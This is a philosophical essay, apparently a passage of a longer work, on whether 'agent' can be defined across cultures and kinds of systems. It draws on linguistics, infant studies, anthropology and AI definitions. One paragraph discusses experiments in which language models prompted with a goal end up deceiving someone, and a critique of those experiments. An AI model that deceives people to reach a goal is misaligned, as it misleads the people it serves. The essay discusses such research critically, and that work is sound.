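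The first is individuality. An agent needs a boundary, and we can often draw it in more than one reasonable place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The same is true of a learning program that includes a neural network and a random number generator. If we leave the early layers of the network outside the boundary, the program receives different observations, and its best policy can change.

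Second, the agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the ball and its operator cause the fall. Making this distinction exact requires a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables the model includes.

The third is having a goal. Abel and colleagues observe that we can attribute a goal to anything. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to separate these from meaningful goals, such as Dennett's question of whether the description is useful.

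The fourth is adaptation. A vacuum cleaner might suck when it detects dirt and move when it doesn't. Its behavior changes in response to its surroundings, but the rule it follows never changes. Whether it adapts depends on whether we count changes in behavior or only changes in the rule.

Here are two frames for an ordinary thermostat with a dial:

| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
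| Boundary | the thermostat and the heater | the thermostat alone |
| Source of action | we take the dial's setting as given, so the switching starts inside | we include the person who set the dial, so the switching starts with her |
| Meaningful goal | any goal that helps a tenant predict the temperature | only a goal that predicts better than the wiring diagram |
| Adaptation | any change in output | only a change in the rule |
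| Verdict | an agent | not an agent |

Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They show that some verdicts change with the frame. For example, they claim only that there are cases in which two plausible sets of variables give different answers about the source of an action. Some systems might still count as agents in every reasonable frame. A bird looking for food might be one, since we would have to draw a rather strange boundary to conclude that it isn't an agent.

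A definition can be universal even if it requires choosing a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a speed of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. One definition of speed covers both, and it applies to anything that moves. Similarly, we could define "agent relative to a frame" and apply it to thermostats, birds and companies. Anyone who used the same frame would get the same verdict. The definition would be universal in scope but not observer-independent in the strict sense, because two people who choose different frames could reach different verdicts.

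But the comparison with speed has limits. The passenger can work out her speed relative to the ground from her speed relative to the train, whereas Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting a verdict from one frame to another. A frame for agency also includes a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, which is a large part of what we wanted the definition to settle, while people using different frames for speed still agree on what speed is. If one engineer counts any goal that helps a tenant and another counts only goals that give better predictions than the wiring diagram, they may mean different things by "agent". Naming their frames is a useful way to show this, but it doesn't settle which meaning they should adopt.

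A frame can also be named precisely and still be useless. Someone could publish the language in which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy, and everyone who used it would agree on the scores. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's stance might become a rule for choosing the one that predicts or explains best. Such a rule would rule out treating the rock as an agent, because giving it the goal of being a rock adds no new predictions. It would work less well for the thermostat, because the tenant and the technician would still choose different frames.

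## Do all cultures share the concepts the definition uses?

The tenant and the technician disagree about the thermostat, but both think about it in English. Someone who grew up speaking Samoan, or Kalam in Papua New Guinea, might count different things as acting, wanting or being intelligent. If so, a definition that uses these concepts would depend on how some people happen to speak.

Researchers have studied the concepts in the definition by different methods, from comparing grammars to timing how long babies look at moving shapes. The evidence that all cultures share these concepts is stronger for some than for others.

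### Acting, and saying who acted

In English, "the boy" has the same form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Speakers of many other languages mark "the boy" differently when he throws something than when he falls. Timaite and Castelle point out in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that researchers can use this pattern, which linguists call ergative, to identify whom speakers treat as an agent. Samoan speakers, for example, put the word *e* before the words for whoever acts on something, as in *e le tama* ("the youth").

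The linguistic anthropologist Alessandro Duranti studied this marking in the council meetings of a Samoan village, where speakers argue over who deserves credit or blame. A speaker who names someone as the ergative agent of an event openly presents that person as having brought it about. Laura Ahearn discussed work of this kind in *Language and Agency* (2001), a review of research in anthropology. In a passage that Timaite and Castelle quote, she advises against asking who has more or less agency, since agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". She wanted researchers to study how particular societies shape agency.

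The Samoan evidence shows that people choose how plainly to say who did something. English speakers make the same choice when they say "the vase broke" instead of "I broke the vase". Samoan grammar makes the choice easier for outsiders to see, but that isn't evidence that Samoans have a different concept of acting.

A comparison of two neighboring Australian languages suggests similar caution. Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, notes that the subjects of "think", "say", "do", "see" and "hear" all take the ergative form in Yankunytjatjara, while in Arrernte only the subjects of "do", "see" and "hear" take it. If the marking expressed a theory of agency, Yankunytjatjara speakers would consider thinking an action and Arrernte speakers would not. Goddard argues that the marking has no meaning with such basic verbs, because otherwise "someone" would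 mean something different with each verb. He makes an exception where speakers can choose between two forms. Duranti was studying choices between ways of describing an event, so his findings are compatible with Goddard's argument.

People may also share a concept of acting but disagree about what can act. In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, the anthropologist Irving Hallowell (1960) explained that Ojibwe grammar puts stones in the same class as living things. He asked an old Ojibwe man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered that some were, but not all. The grammar did not determine his view of any particular stone, but he was willing to consider a possibility that most English speakers would dismiss.

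The psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama describe two models people use to explain actions. In the individual model, which they consider common among middle-class Americans, an action comes from a person's own preferences and abilities. In the joint model, which they consider common in Japan, it comes from people responding to one another. *Going for the Gold* (2006), which they wrote with several colleagues, compares American and Japanese coverage of Olympic athletes. The American coverage concentrated on the athletes' personal strengths, while the Japanese coverage included more about their backgrounds and feelings. This is good evidence that the two countries tend to explain success differently, but people in both understood that the athletes were trying to win.

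### Recognizing a goal

Studies of infants are useful here because infants have had little time to learn a culture and cannot yet talk about goals. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a film of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They repeated the film until the infants lost interest, then took the barrier away.

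The infants now looked longer when the circle made its old jump than when it went straight across. If they had been following only the movement, the straight path should have interested them more, because it was new. They apparently expected the circle to take the shortest way to the same place. Other infants, who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way, did not look longer at the jump.

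Longer looking is evidence of surprise, but an infant could be surprised without having anything like an adult's concept of a goal. The study also can't show what all cultures share, because the infants came from a single culture. But it makes it unlikely that people learn to see goals only by learning a word such as "goal".

In *Accurate Judgments of Intention from Motion Cues Alone* (2005), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues showed films of two moving shapes to adults in Germany and to Shuar adults, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. People had steered the shapes, following instructions to chase or court, for example. Both groups of viewers identified the intentions much more often than they would have by guessing, although the shapes had no faces or bodies.

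Two groups are a small sample, but these two are so different that a purely German habit is an unlikely explanation. The task was fairly easy in one respect, because viewers chose from intentions the researchers had named. A Shuar viewer who picks "chasing" recognizes the same pattern as a German viewer, but may have a different view of what goes on inside the chaser.

Societies vary, however, in how much intentions matter to their moral judgments. In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), Barrett and another group of colleagues questioned 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. The participants judged stories about wrongs such as theft and poisoning, committed either on purpose or by accident.

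People in every society studied took intentions or excuses into account to some degree, but how much they did so, and for which kinds of wrong, varied greatly. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, whether someone acted on purpose made very little difference to how people judged the act. The islanders may still be able to tell an accident from a deliberate act, since someone can know that a neighbor took the wrong bag by mistake and still hold that he owes the full penalty. The study counts against a universal rule for assigning blame, but it doesn't settle whether everyone recognizes intentions in the same way.

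### Being intelligent

Of the definition's main terms, "intelligent" is the least widely shared across cultures. For *The Organisation of Luo Conceptions of Intelligence* (2001), Elena Grigorenko, Robert Sternberg and colleagues interviewed people in a Kenyan village and found four relevant words in the Luo language. *Rieko* covers knowledge and skill, and is the closest to what schools test. *Luoro* is respect and consideration for others, *winjo* is understanding how to handle a situation, and *paro* is roughly initiative.

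By this standard, a child who is quick at arithmetic but rude to her grandmother lacks part of intelligence. A champion chess program might score well on *rieko* but have no *luoro*. The researchers chose which Luo words to compare with "intelligence", and some of those words may describe what makes a good child more broadly. That possibility does little to support universality, because it suggests that Luo has no exact counterpart of the English word.

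In *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific*, Wierzbicka makes a similar case against "mind", a word in Rosenbloom's definition of an agent. All cultures seem to agree that a person has a body and another part that people can't see, but they understand that unseen part differently. English speakers talk of an inquiring or a brilliant mind. The nearest Danish word, *sind*, has to do with character and deeper feelings, and a Dane can ask whether someone living near the Danish-German border has a Danish *sind* or a German one.

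A scientist can still stipulate a meaning for "mind", as Rosenbloom does, or for "intelligent", but can't claim that the definition describes something everyone already recognizes.

### A vocabulary that every language might contain

Wierzbicka thinks that every language can express "want", "know", "think" and "feel" exactly, unlike "mind". According to her theory of semantic primes, developed with Goddard, each language has a small core of meanings that nobody can define in simpler words. These primes, which linguists write in capitals, include SOMEONE, SOMETHING, DO, HAPPEN, WANT and KNOW.

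Other words are supposed to break down into primes. For instance, Goddard analyzes "Pete broke the window" roughly as follows: Pete did something to the window; because of this, something happened to it; after this, it was not one thing any more. He insists on ordinary words so that native speakers can substitute the paraphrase for the original and judge whether the meaning has changed.

This also gives a way to test a proposed prime, such as SAY. Someone might define "X said something to Y" as "X did something because X wanted Y to know something." That definition fails because a man who leaves his boots in the hall so that his wife will know he is home fits it, but he hasn't said anything. Goddard grants that no series of failures can prove that a meaning is indefinable, since someone may think of a better definition later.

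The theory offers an explanation for why the five attempts discussed earlier to build up the concept of an agent all left wanting or trying undefined. If WANT is a prime, it cannot be defined in simpler terms. And if every language has a word for it, leaving it undefined does not favor speakers of English.

To test whether the primes are universal, linguists took a list based on English and other European languages and looked for equivalents elsewhere. The first large collection of these studies, from 1994, covered sixteen languages, of which only French was European. The studies found equivalents for almost all the primes in almost all the languages. The list has since grown, going from 14 primes in 1972 to a final total of 65 in 2014, according to Wierzbicka (2021) in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*.

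That is an impressive result for such different languages, but the method makes agreement easier to find. A linguist who starts with WANT on a list is likely to keep looking until something matches. The result would be more convincing if linguists had first analyzed each language separately, down to its own indefinable words, and then compared the lists. Goddard agrees that this would be ideal, and said in 2002 that nobody had done it in full for a language other than English. Linguists also debate which evidence to use. Boas (2025) compares the primes with FrameNet, a database that describes words through the typical situations they evoke, and finds important differences in how the two approaches use corpus data and in how reproducible and falsifiable they are.

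Even the word "system" raises a difficulty, because a system has parts. Speakers of Acehnese and of Yankunytjatjara, an Australian language, use the same word for "part" as for "thing" or "what", and some linguists deny that Warlpiri, another Australian language, has a word for "part" at all. Wierzbicka replies that Warlpiri speakers can say that a body "has" many things, such as a head and arms, and that "has" can't mean ownership here because bodies don't own anything. David Nash and David Wilkins maintain that the verb expresses possession. Either way, Warlpiri speakers can evidently talk about heads and arms. The linguists disagree about whether the language has an expression that means exactly "part".

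DO presents a similar problem. In Kalam, one verb stem, *g-*, can express DO, HAPPEN or FEEL, and a single sentence can mean either "What's happened?" or "What has he done?" This matters because the definition treats acting as more than being a place where things happen. Goddard argues that the stem has several meanings. Only a question about what someone did has to be about a person, and he doubts that Kalam speakers are indifferent to this difference.

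In Bunuba, a language of northwestern Australia, a question with the root *ma-* can ask what a woman did, said, thought or felt, or what happened. The linguist Emily Knight asked speakers how they would say "I know what you said, but what are you thinking?" They added "mouth" or "words" for saying and "head" for thinking, which is good evidence that they distinguish saying from thinking. Alan Rumsey, who has also studied the language, thinks that *ma-* has one undivided meaning covering both doing and saying. Knight's example doesn't settle whether he is right, since people can distinguish two things without having a separate word meaning for each. For example, English speakers distinguish a mother's brother from a father's brother, but "uncle" has a single meaning that covers both.

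### The dispute over WANT

In 2008, the linguist Olesya Khanina questioned whether WANT is universal. She surveyed how speakers of 73 languages express wanting and found that the words they use typically have other meanings too, such as liking, needing or being about to do something. She concluded that each language groups wanting with some selection of related situations. She argued that if a language always expresses wanting together with something else, we have no good reason to say that it has a word for WANT.

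Goddard and Wierzbicka replied in 2010 that her survey was valuable but that her conclusion didn't follow. They thought she had decided in advance not to recognize that one word can have several meanings, and that she had misunderstood what it takes for a word to express a prime. Khanina responded in *Reply to Goddard and Wierzbicka*.

The Spanish verb *querer* can mean to want or to love. A nurse can say *No lo quiero, pero quiero ayudarlo*, "I don't love him, but I want to help him", without contradicting herself, so the verb seems to have two meanings, one of which is WANT. Goddard makes a similar case for the Yankunytjatjara verb *mukuringanyi*, which can mean to want or to be fond of. It can mean to be fond of only when its object is a person, and speakers can partly explain this meaning in terms of wanting, because being fond of someone includes wanting to do good things for them.

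Other cases are less clear. NSM Approach, a website that collects research on the primes, reports that Kalam has two partial equivalents of WANT, and that for some other primes, such as KNOW, it has one word with a wider meaning. It is an open question whether such a word has several senses or one general sense that listeners narrow from context. Goddard's own rule is that nobody should claim a word has two meanings without evidence from within the language, so the dispute can't be settled for all 73 languages at once. Goddard and Wierzbicka have the better argument where speakers can deny one meaning and affirm the other, as in Spanish, while Khanina has the better argument where nobody can find such a sentence.

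Some languages have no verb for wanting. According to WALS's *'Want' Complement Subjects*, a chapter in an atlas of the world's languages, quite a few express it with a marker that can be an ending on another verb. Goddard accepts endings as equivalents of primes. But an ending meaning "want to" needs a verb to attach to, so it may not be enough for a sentence like "I want this". Japanese has both an ending, *-tai*, and a separate word, *hosii*, according to NSM Approach's *Browsing results for WANT*. A language with only the ending would be a harder case. Harkins (1995), in *Desire in language and thought*, compared such constructions across many languages and looked for both universal and local elements.

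Khanina's argument is about whether wanting is a separate unit of meaning in every language. A culture-independent definition needs it to be one if the definition is to be stated in words. Even if Khanina is right, her argument doesn't show that some people lack wants or can't recognize them in others; the infants watching the circle, for example, had no word for wanting.

### Can a something want?

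We can now try to restate the definition in primes. A goal-directed system acts in a way that depends on which actions would bring about an objective. "System", "depends" and "objective" are not on the list. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) also tells authors to avoid "and", "or" and relative clauses, because these are not universal. One possible version is:

- This someone wants something to happen.
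- Because of this, this someone does something.
- If it can't happen like this, this someone does something else.
- This someone does this because this someone wants the same thing to happen.

The third line replaces the idea of dependence. It covers a mouse that changes direction when the ice changes, but not one that keeps heading toward the smell of cheese. The line loses some of the original meaning, because a system might pick the right action at the first attempt and never have to do something else, but the "if" preserves most of the idea.

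The word "someone" is a harder problem. The original definition is about systems, and a thermostat seems to be a something. Yet every example the chart gives for WANT and DO has "I" or "someone" as its subject. A something can happen, move or touch something else. Griffith University's *Metalanguage syntax* explains that each verb limits the nouns that can go with it, and lists "someone does something" as the simplest pattern for DO. Neither page forbids "something wants", and the chart shows only some of the possible combinations. But writers are supposed to keep to the permitted patterns, and "something wants" isn't among those listed.

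English speakers do say that a car doesn't want to start. A defender of the theory could treat this as an extended use, as Goddard does with "her words moved me", where nobody physically moves. At a symposium on agency in Montreal in May 2026, the computer scientist Audrey Durand warned that words such as "wanting" make it hard to tell a metaphor from a real claim about a machine. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that Durand worried less about the words than about the conclusions people draw from them.

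One way around the problem is to call the machine a someone. The prime SOMEONE is not limited to human beings, since Yankunytjatjara speakers use their word for it to refer to God, whom they would never call a person. But if we call a thermostat a someone, we have already decided much of what the definition was supposed to help us decide.

We could instead attribute the wanting to a person: someone wanted something to happen, and because of this, this someone did something to this something. That fits the thermostat's manufacturer and resembles the "human-defined objectives" of US law. It doesn't fit the warehouse robot that took parcels to a green door, because nobody had wanted it to do that.

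A third version would use LIKE, as in "people can think that things happen with this something like they happen when someone wants something." This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. It makes the definition depend explicitly on what people think, so the definition is no longer observer-independent.

Finally, the definition could avoid WANT and DO: "When something happens in this place, something else happens to this something. Because of this, after some time, this place is like it was before." This wording fits a thermostat in a cold room, but it also fits a pond that overflows after rain.

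Two of the senses of "universal" therefore conflict. If the definition uses WANT and SOMEONE, it is plausibly culture-independent but no longer clearly applies to machines. Removing those concepts makes it apply to machines, but also makes it broad enough to include ponds. An engineer can avoid the conflict by stipulating a technical sense of "objective", but not every language already has that concept.

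The infants' response to the circle makes the restriction look a little less firm. They seem to have expected a colored shape to have a goal, and the adults in Germany and Ecuador readily said that one shape was chasing another. Perhaps they treated the shapes as someones during the film. If people everywhere do this so easily, the distinction between someone and something may be universal, while whether a thing counts as someone may depend on how it moves.

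### Is agency something that other people grant?

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to search for the right properties. In their view, agency arises in social relations, when people treat someone or something as answerable for what happens, and is not a property of an individual system. Two people who share a language and a culture can therefore disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent, and an experiment that Timaite and Castelle cite found that people do.

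The anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behavior, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability concerns how other people respond. They may praise or blame the agent, ask for reasons, or recognize that the agent had a right or a duty to act. A girl who borrows her brother's bicycle shows flexibility when she waits until he is out, and he holds her accountable when he asks what gave her the right to take it.

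Timaite and Castelle then searched for influential AI papers from the mid-1990s onward, followed the citations in both directions, and selected a few typical definitions. All six definitions they chose from the 1990s require control and design.

| Definition | Anticipating others | Any form of accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Pattie Maes (1993) | no | no |
| Cristiano Castelfranchi (1994) | yes | yes, obligation |
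| Russell and Norvig (1995) | no | no |
| Tim Smithers (1995) | no | no |
| Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) | no | no |
| Franklin and Graesser (1997) | no | no |

Castelfranchi is the exception because he thought that an agent whose actions help another can expect a favor in return. Some of the other entries are debatable. For example, Wooldridge and Jennings list obligation among the human concepts in their stronger notion of agency, but they mean a state we attribute to the system, and perhaps not a duty that others can enforce.

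From this, Timaite and Castelle conclude that the AI researchers' notion of agency is incoherent if we take accountability to be fundamental to it. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. An engineer who stipulates that an agent senses and acts has left accountability out on purpose, which doesn't make the definition incoherent. The table shows that most of these researchers were defining something other than what anthropologists study. Since Timaite and Castelle picked the definitions as typical examples, we also can't use the table to estimate how common the omission was.

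Timaite and Castelle have a stronger point about experiments on deception. Some researchers instruct a language model to want a result that it can reach only by deceiving someone, and then report that it deceives. Timaite and Castelle object that, before the experiment begins, these researchers have already treated the model as an agent with instructions to follow. The criticism is fair when the prompt supplies both the goal and the means. It has less force against a test that changes the effects of a system's actions and checks whether its behavior adapts, because the result doesn't depend on whether anyone regards the system as answerable.

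The main reply to Timaite and Castelle's account is that how people attribute agency and how a system works are separate questions. California gave a company permission to run self-driving cars and later withdrew it, which they use as an example of society granting agency and taking it back. But a car's ability to find another route around a closed road need not change on the day its permit ends. If one town holds a delivery robot responsible for what it does and another treats it as just a tool, the robot will respond to a blocked pavement in the same way in both.

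Some speakers in Montreal also treated agency as a property of the system, not something observers attribute to it. Facal reports the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi's view that language models behave like agents but have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so people risk trusting them as something they are not. Xabier Barandiaran argued that genuine agents actively maintain themselves and that outcomes matter to them, and he finds this in living things but not in current AI. Both could be wrong about AI, but if a system were an agent simply because people saw it as one, it would make no sense to warn them that they were mistaken.

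Much of the relational account is compatible with this reply. Whether someone has a right or a duty does depend on other people, much as a banknote is money only because people accept it, so nobody could tell by measuring a robot that it was entitled to cross a road. Researchers still choose where to draw a system's boundary and which goals count as meaningful, as Abel and colleagues argued, and they learned to make such choices in a particular community. Timaite and Castelle are also right to worry about companies that call a product an agent to shift blame onto it.

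They describe Enfield and Kockelman's conception as more culturally universal than those of AI researchers. The 2016 study of moral judgment gives this some support, because people in all ten societies judged wrongdoers and considered, to some extent, their reasons for acting. But it also found that the grounds for blame vary. A definition of an agent as someone who is answerable might therefore apply in every society but count different individuals as agents, depending on what each society accepts as an excuse.

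At the Montreal symposium, participants asked whether philosophers who tie agency to self-reflection and autonomy have described something universal or one culture's idea of a person. They did not settle the question, and the speakers were not well placed to, since all of them worked at universities in Europe or North America. One of the organizers was a research group whose responsibilities include Indigenous engagement, but Facal's report contains no Indigenous account of agency. The view of Hallowell's old man, that some stones were alive, would have been relevant.

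## Does a science of goal-directed systems need universal concepts?

If philosophers have described only one culture's idea of a person, that may or may not be a problem for a science of goal-directed systems. One argument that it is a problem goes as follows:

1. A science looks for generalizations that hold across its objects.
2. The objects of this science include animals, machines and organizations.
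3. If researchers took their concept of an agent from one culture's view of persons, their generalizations would depend on that view.
4. So the science needs concepts that are free of any one culture's view of persons.

The first step would be too strong if it meant that every generalization must cover every object. Zoologists know many things about mammals that aren't true of insects, but they need some concepts that apply to both to compare them. The need for such comparisons is a good reason to want a definition that is universal in scope.

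The third step is the weakest, because where a concept comes from doesn't determine what people need to know to apply it. James Watt introduced horsepower to compare steam engines with working horses, but an engineer who has never seen a horse can still measure an engine's horsepower. The test in which experimenters change the ice under a mouse may likewise be based partly on how English speakers think about acting for a reason. Even so, a Shuar hunter and a German engineer who both ran the test should record the same choices by the mouse.

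The step is correct for concepts that people can apply only with judgments they learned from their culture. Suppose researchers defined an agent as anything that deserves blame for the harm it does. People from Los Angeles and Yasawa would probably classify some cases differently, so any generalization about "agents" would depend on who classified them.

The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. The science needs concepts that people from any culture can learn to apply with the same results, but no culture has to have them already. For example, no language had a word for entropy until the physicist Rudolf Clausius invented one in 1865.

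A culture can still influence which questions researchers ask. Poole and Mackworth note in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that an ant colony can act more intelligently than any ant in it. A researcher who thinks of agents as individuals may test ants one at a time and miss this, even if all the results are true.

### Whose terms?

Anthropologists argued for decades about whether researchers can describe people in neutral terms. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces the dispute to the linguist Kenneth Pike, who coined "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetic description records the sounds of any language in one shared notation, while a phonemic description covers only the differences that matter to speakers of a particular language. English speakers treat "rip" and "lip" as different words, but they hear the same word when a Scot and a Londoner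 say "great" with different *r* sounds.

Pike extended the distinction to all human behavior. An etic description uses categories a researcher sets up in advance to compare cultures. An emic description uses the distinctions that members of one culture treat as significant, consciously or not. Two politicians might make the same statement in parliament, one to get a bill passed and the other to delay it. An etic description based on a ready-made list of speech acts might put both in the same category, while an emic description would separate them by purpose. Pike wanted researchers to combine the two descriptions, like the two pictures in a stereoscope.

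The anthropologist Marvin Harris put more trust in etic description. Farmers in southern India told him that they fed male and female calves equally, but the males died more often, which the farmers attributed to weakness. Harris pointed out that they had no use for male draft animals and that Hindu custom forbade slaughter. He concluded that they were culling the males by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. He thus attributed to the farmers an objective that they did not acknowledge. The death rates alone would be weak evidence for it, since male calves might really be weaker, but the way the farmers fed them is stronger evidence.

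Pike objected that etic categories have no special status. He argued that scientists also belong to a community with its own language and habits, so their supposedly neutral terms are just that community's emic terms. Harris replied that accepting this would mean giving up hope of a science of human social life. His reply explains what would be lost if Pike were right, but it isn't evidence that Pike was wrong.

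Harris had a better answer: scientists must justify their categories by showing that they contribute to theories that make testable predictions. This is compatible with much of what Pike said. Researchers may take a category from their own culture and still discover, by testing it elsewhere, that it works badly.

Researchers often do start from their own culture. According to Lancaster University's *Emic-etic distinction*, etic researchers typically take models and instruments from the West and try them out in contrasting cultures. For example, people everywhere make moral judgments, but a psychologist who scores them all on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development is using an imposed etic. Berry, in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, argues that researchers can combine intensive work within one culture with comparison across cultures. They start from the imposed category, study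 how people in the other culture understand the matter, and build a derived etic from what the category and that understanding share.

This procedure is useful for companies and villages, whose members can explain which distinctions matter to them. It is harder to apply to a thermostat or a mouse, which can't correct the researcher's categories, so the researcher has to rely on experiments, such as changing the ice.

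### From touch to thermometers

The history of temperature is encouraging for a science that has to start from a human point of view. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists went from the feeling of hot and cold to a measured quantity. Their early instruments only showed whether something was getting warmer, which people could roughly check by touch. Later instruments had numbered scales based on fixed points, such as the boiling point of water.

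It was hard to check whether thermometer readings were right. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing that required comparing the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which nobody could measure without a thermometer they already trusted. In the nineteenth century, Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed too much at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

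People first accepted thermometers partly because they agreed with touch, but eventually used them to correct it. If we hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. We trust the thermometer over our hands. The concept of temperature began with what people felt on their skin, but it now also applies to stars.

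Research on agents could develop in a similar way. Researchers could start with cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as a mouse looking for cheese, build a test around them, and then trust the test over their first impressions about rocks and thermostats. But different kinds of thermometer gave roughly the same readings at ordinary temperatures, whereas definitions of agents already give conflicting answers about simple machines.

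The word "agent" may cover more than one thing, as "hot" did. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black distinguished temperature from the quantity of heat, partly because melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Before that, people could argue about how "hot" something was without noticing that they meant different quantities.

### Wind, gravity and a lamp

A concept that applies to everything can still be of little use to a science. Poole and Mackworth defined an agent as something that acts in an environment. Their examples in the section *Agents* of their textbook's first edition include a person, a robot, a dog, a worm, the wind, gravity, a lamp, and a program that buys and sells.

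Almost nothing interesting is true of everything on this list. The same section also claims that agents receive information through their sensors and that their actions depend on it. This is true of the dog and the robot but not of gravity, which has no sensors.

Poole and Mackworth can reply that the chapter is about purposive agents, the ones that have preferences, and that they group the rest together as "nature". But then the chapter relies on the narrower concept of a purposive agent. They also treat whether an agent is purposive as a modeling assumption, and allow that for some applications one might model a dog as non-purposive. So the useful part of the classification depends on who is making the model.

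The second edition, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, describes an agent as a combination of perception, reasoning and acting, with examples ranging from a thermostat to a whole society. This excludes gravity, although the section still groups non-purposive agents together as "nature". The third edition, published in 2023, lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries. Although the list of examples has become narrower, the third edition still defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and it mentions wind and rain eroding a landscape as agents that are arguably not computational.

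Mass is a very broad concept, but it is useful to physicists because it appears in exact laws. Nobody has found comparable laws about everything that acts in an environment. The theorems about agents' world-models, for example, cover only systems that meet a standard of performance across many changes to their environment or many goals.

### Three definitions, six systems

Applying three of the definitions to the same systems shows how much depends on which one we choose. Rosenbloom himself classifies language models and companies, and Kenton and colleagues classify the thermostat and a company that sets a price. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and "disputed" marks those that a reasonable reader could reverse.

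| System | Rosenbloom: a goal-oriented being with a mind | *Intelligent Systems*: learns, acts continually, beats chance, consumes energy | Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | disputed: it senses and acts, but may lack a mind and a goal | no: it doesn't learn | no: it would keep switching on a cooler in a cold room |
| Bacterium | yes: he assumes that all natural beings are agents | disputed: it adjusts to recent conditions, which may not be learning | disputed: its descendants would adapt, but a single cell might not |
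| Chess program that never changes | yes: it receives moves, replies to them and aims at checkmate | no: it doesn't learn | disputed: giving it new rules may inform it or replace it |
| Language model answering one prompt | yes: its goal is to produce the most probable next word | no: it stops after answering | disputed: it can't see the effects of its answer, but a prompt can describe them |
| Language model working with tools | yes: it acts and receives the results, though its goal is disputed | disputed: it learns during a task but may forget afterwards | yes, if it notices the change and switches methods |
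| Company | yes: it is a hybrid agent with shared goals | yes: it learns from results and keeps acting | yes: it would set a different price if its customers changed |

The bacterium is hard to classify because it does something like learning. *E. coli* compares the food around it now with the food a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often while conditions are improving. But *Intelligent Systems* defines learning as recording which action worked in which situation, and the bacterium keeps no such record. If someone reversed the effect of its swimming signals, the cell would probably go on sending the same ones. Mutants with reversed signals would then find more food and leave more descendants. So the bacterium and its evolution together would meet the definition, as the thermostat and its designers do.

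Suppose a tournament announces that a player who leaves the opponent without a legal move now wins instead of drawing. The chess program will still avoid such positions when it is ahead. If its programmer changes one line to reflect the new rule, the same search will aim for them. It is unclear whether she has then told the program about the change or built a different program. Kenton and colleagues require that the system can become aware of the change, and note that this is easy with people because we can tell them, but they don't explain what would count as telling a chess program.

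The same difficulty arises with a language model that answers once. The model can't detect that a user always does the opposite of what it recommends, but it may change its recommendation if the prompt mentions this habit.

Rosenbloom considers only a basic language model, without reinforcement learning or other additions. He counts it as an agent because, in his view, it has the explicit goal of predicting words. He treats a user's request as just more input. The request leads to behavior that we can interpret as goal-directed, but the model hasn't adopted the request as a goal.

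The company is the only system that all three definitions include, but two of these classifications are less certain than they seem. Rosenbloom defines an organization as a collection of agents "that is itself an agent", so we must know whether a company is an agent before we can call it an organization. Kenton and colleagues' method wrongly treats a robot and a human as one agent when they share exactly the same objective, so it might also treat a company's employees as a single agent.

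Kenton and colleagues also discuss a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how good those actions will be. They count two agents if the model of the program includes all the variables and one if it leaves some out, and they accept both descriptions as accurate. Similarly, an economist could treat a company as one agent, while its personnel manager could treat it as hundreds.

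MacDermott and colleagues found a further problem with this test. It identifies an agent when we model the mouse on the ice with separate variables for the rules that govern its choice, movement and reward, but not when we leave those variables out, although the two models are essentially the same. Their own score has degrees, which would suit the bacterium. It still wouldn't make the three definitions agree, because learning from experience and adapting to changed effects are different abilities.

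None of the disagreements in the table comes from cultural differences, and people who shared a language and a laboratory would have them too.

### Several concepts instead of one

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects a division in nature and not only our interests. Gold is a standard example because every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains much of how gold behaves. Few biological categories rest on a single feature like that. Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind can also be a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together.

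In animals, sensing, learning and the pursuit of goals may form a natural cluster, because evolution tends to produce them together. Engineers can build them separately. A chess program can plan well without learning, and a language model can discuss a plan in detail without acting on it. So "agent" could be a natural kind among animals without being one among machines.

A pluralist would keep several concepts of goal-directed systems, each for its own purpose. Biologists already do this with "species". One well-known definition groups organisms that can breed with one another, but it doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Microbiologists compare genes instead. The philosopher John Dupré argued that there are many legitimate ways to classify living things, and that the best one depends on what we want to know.

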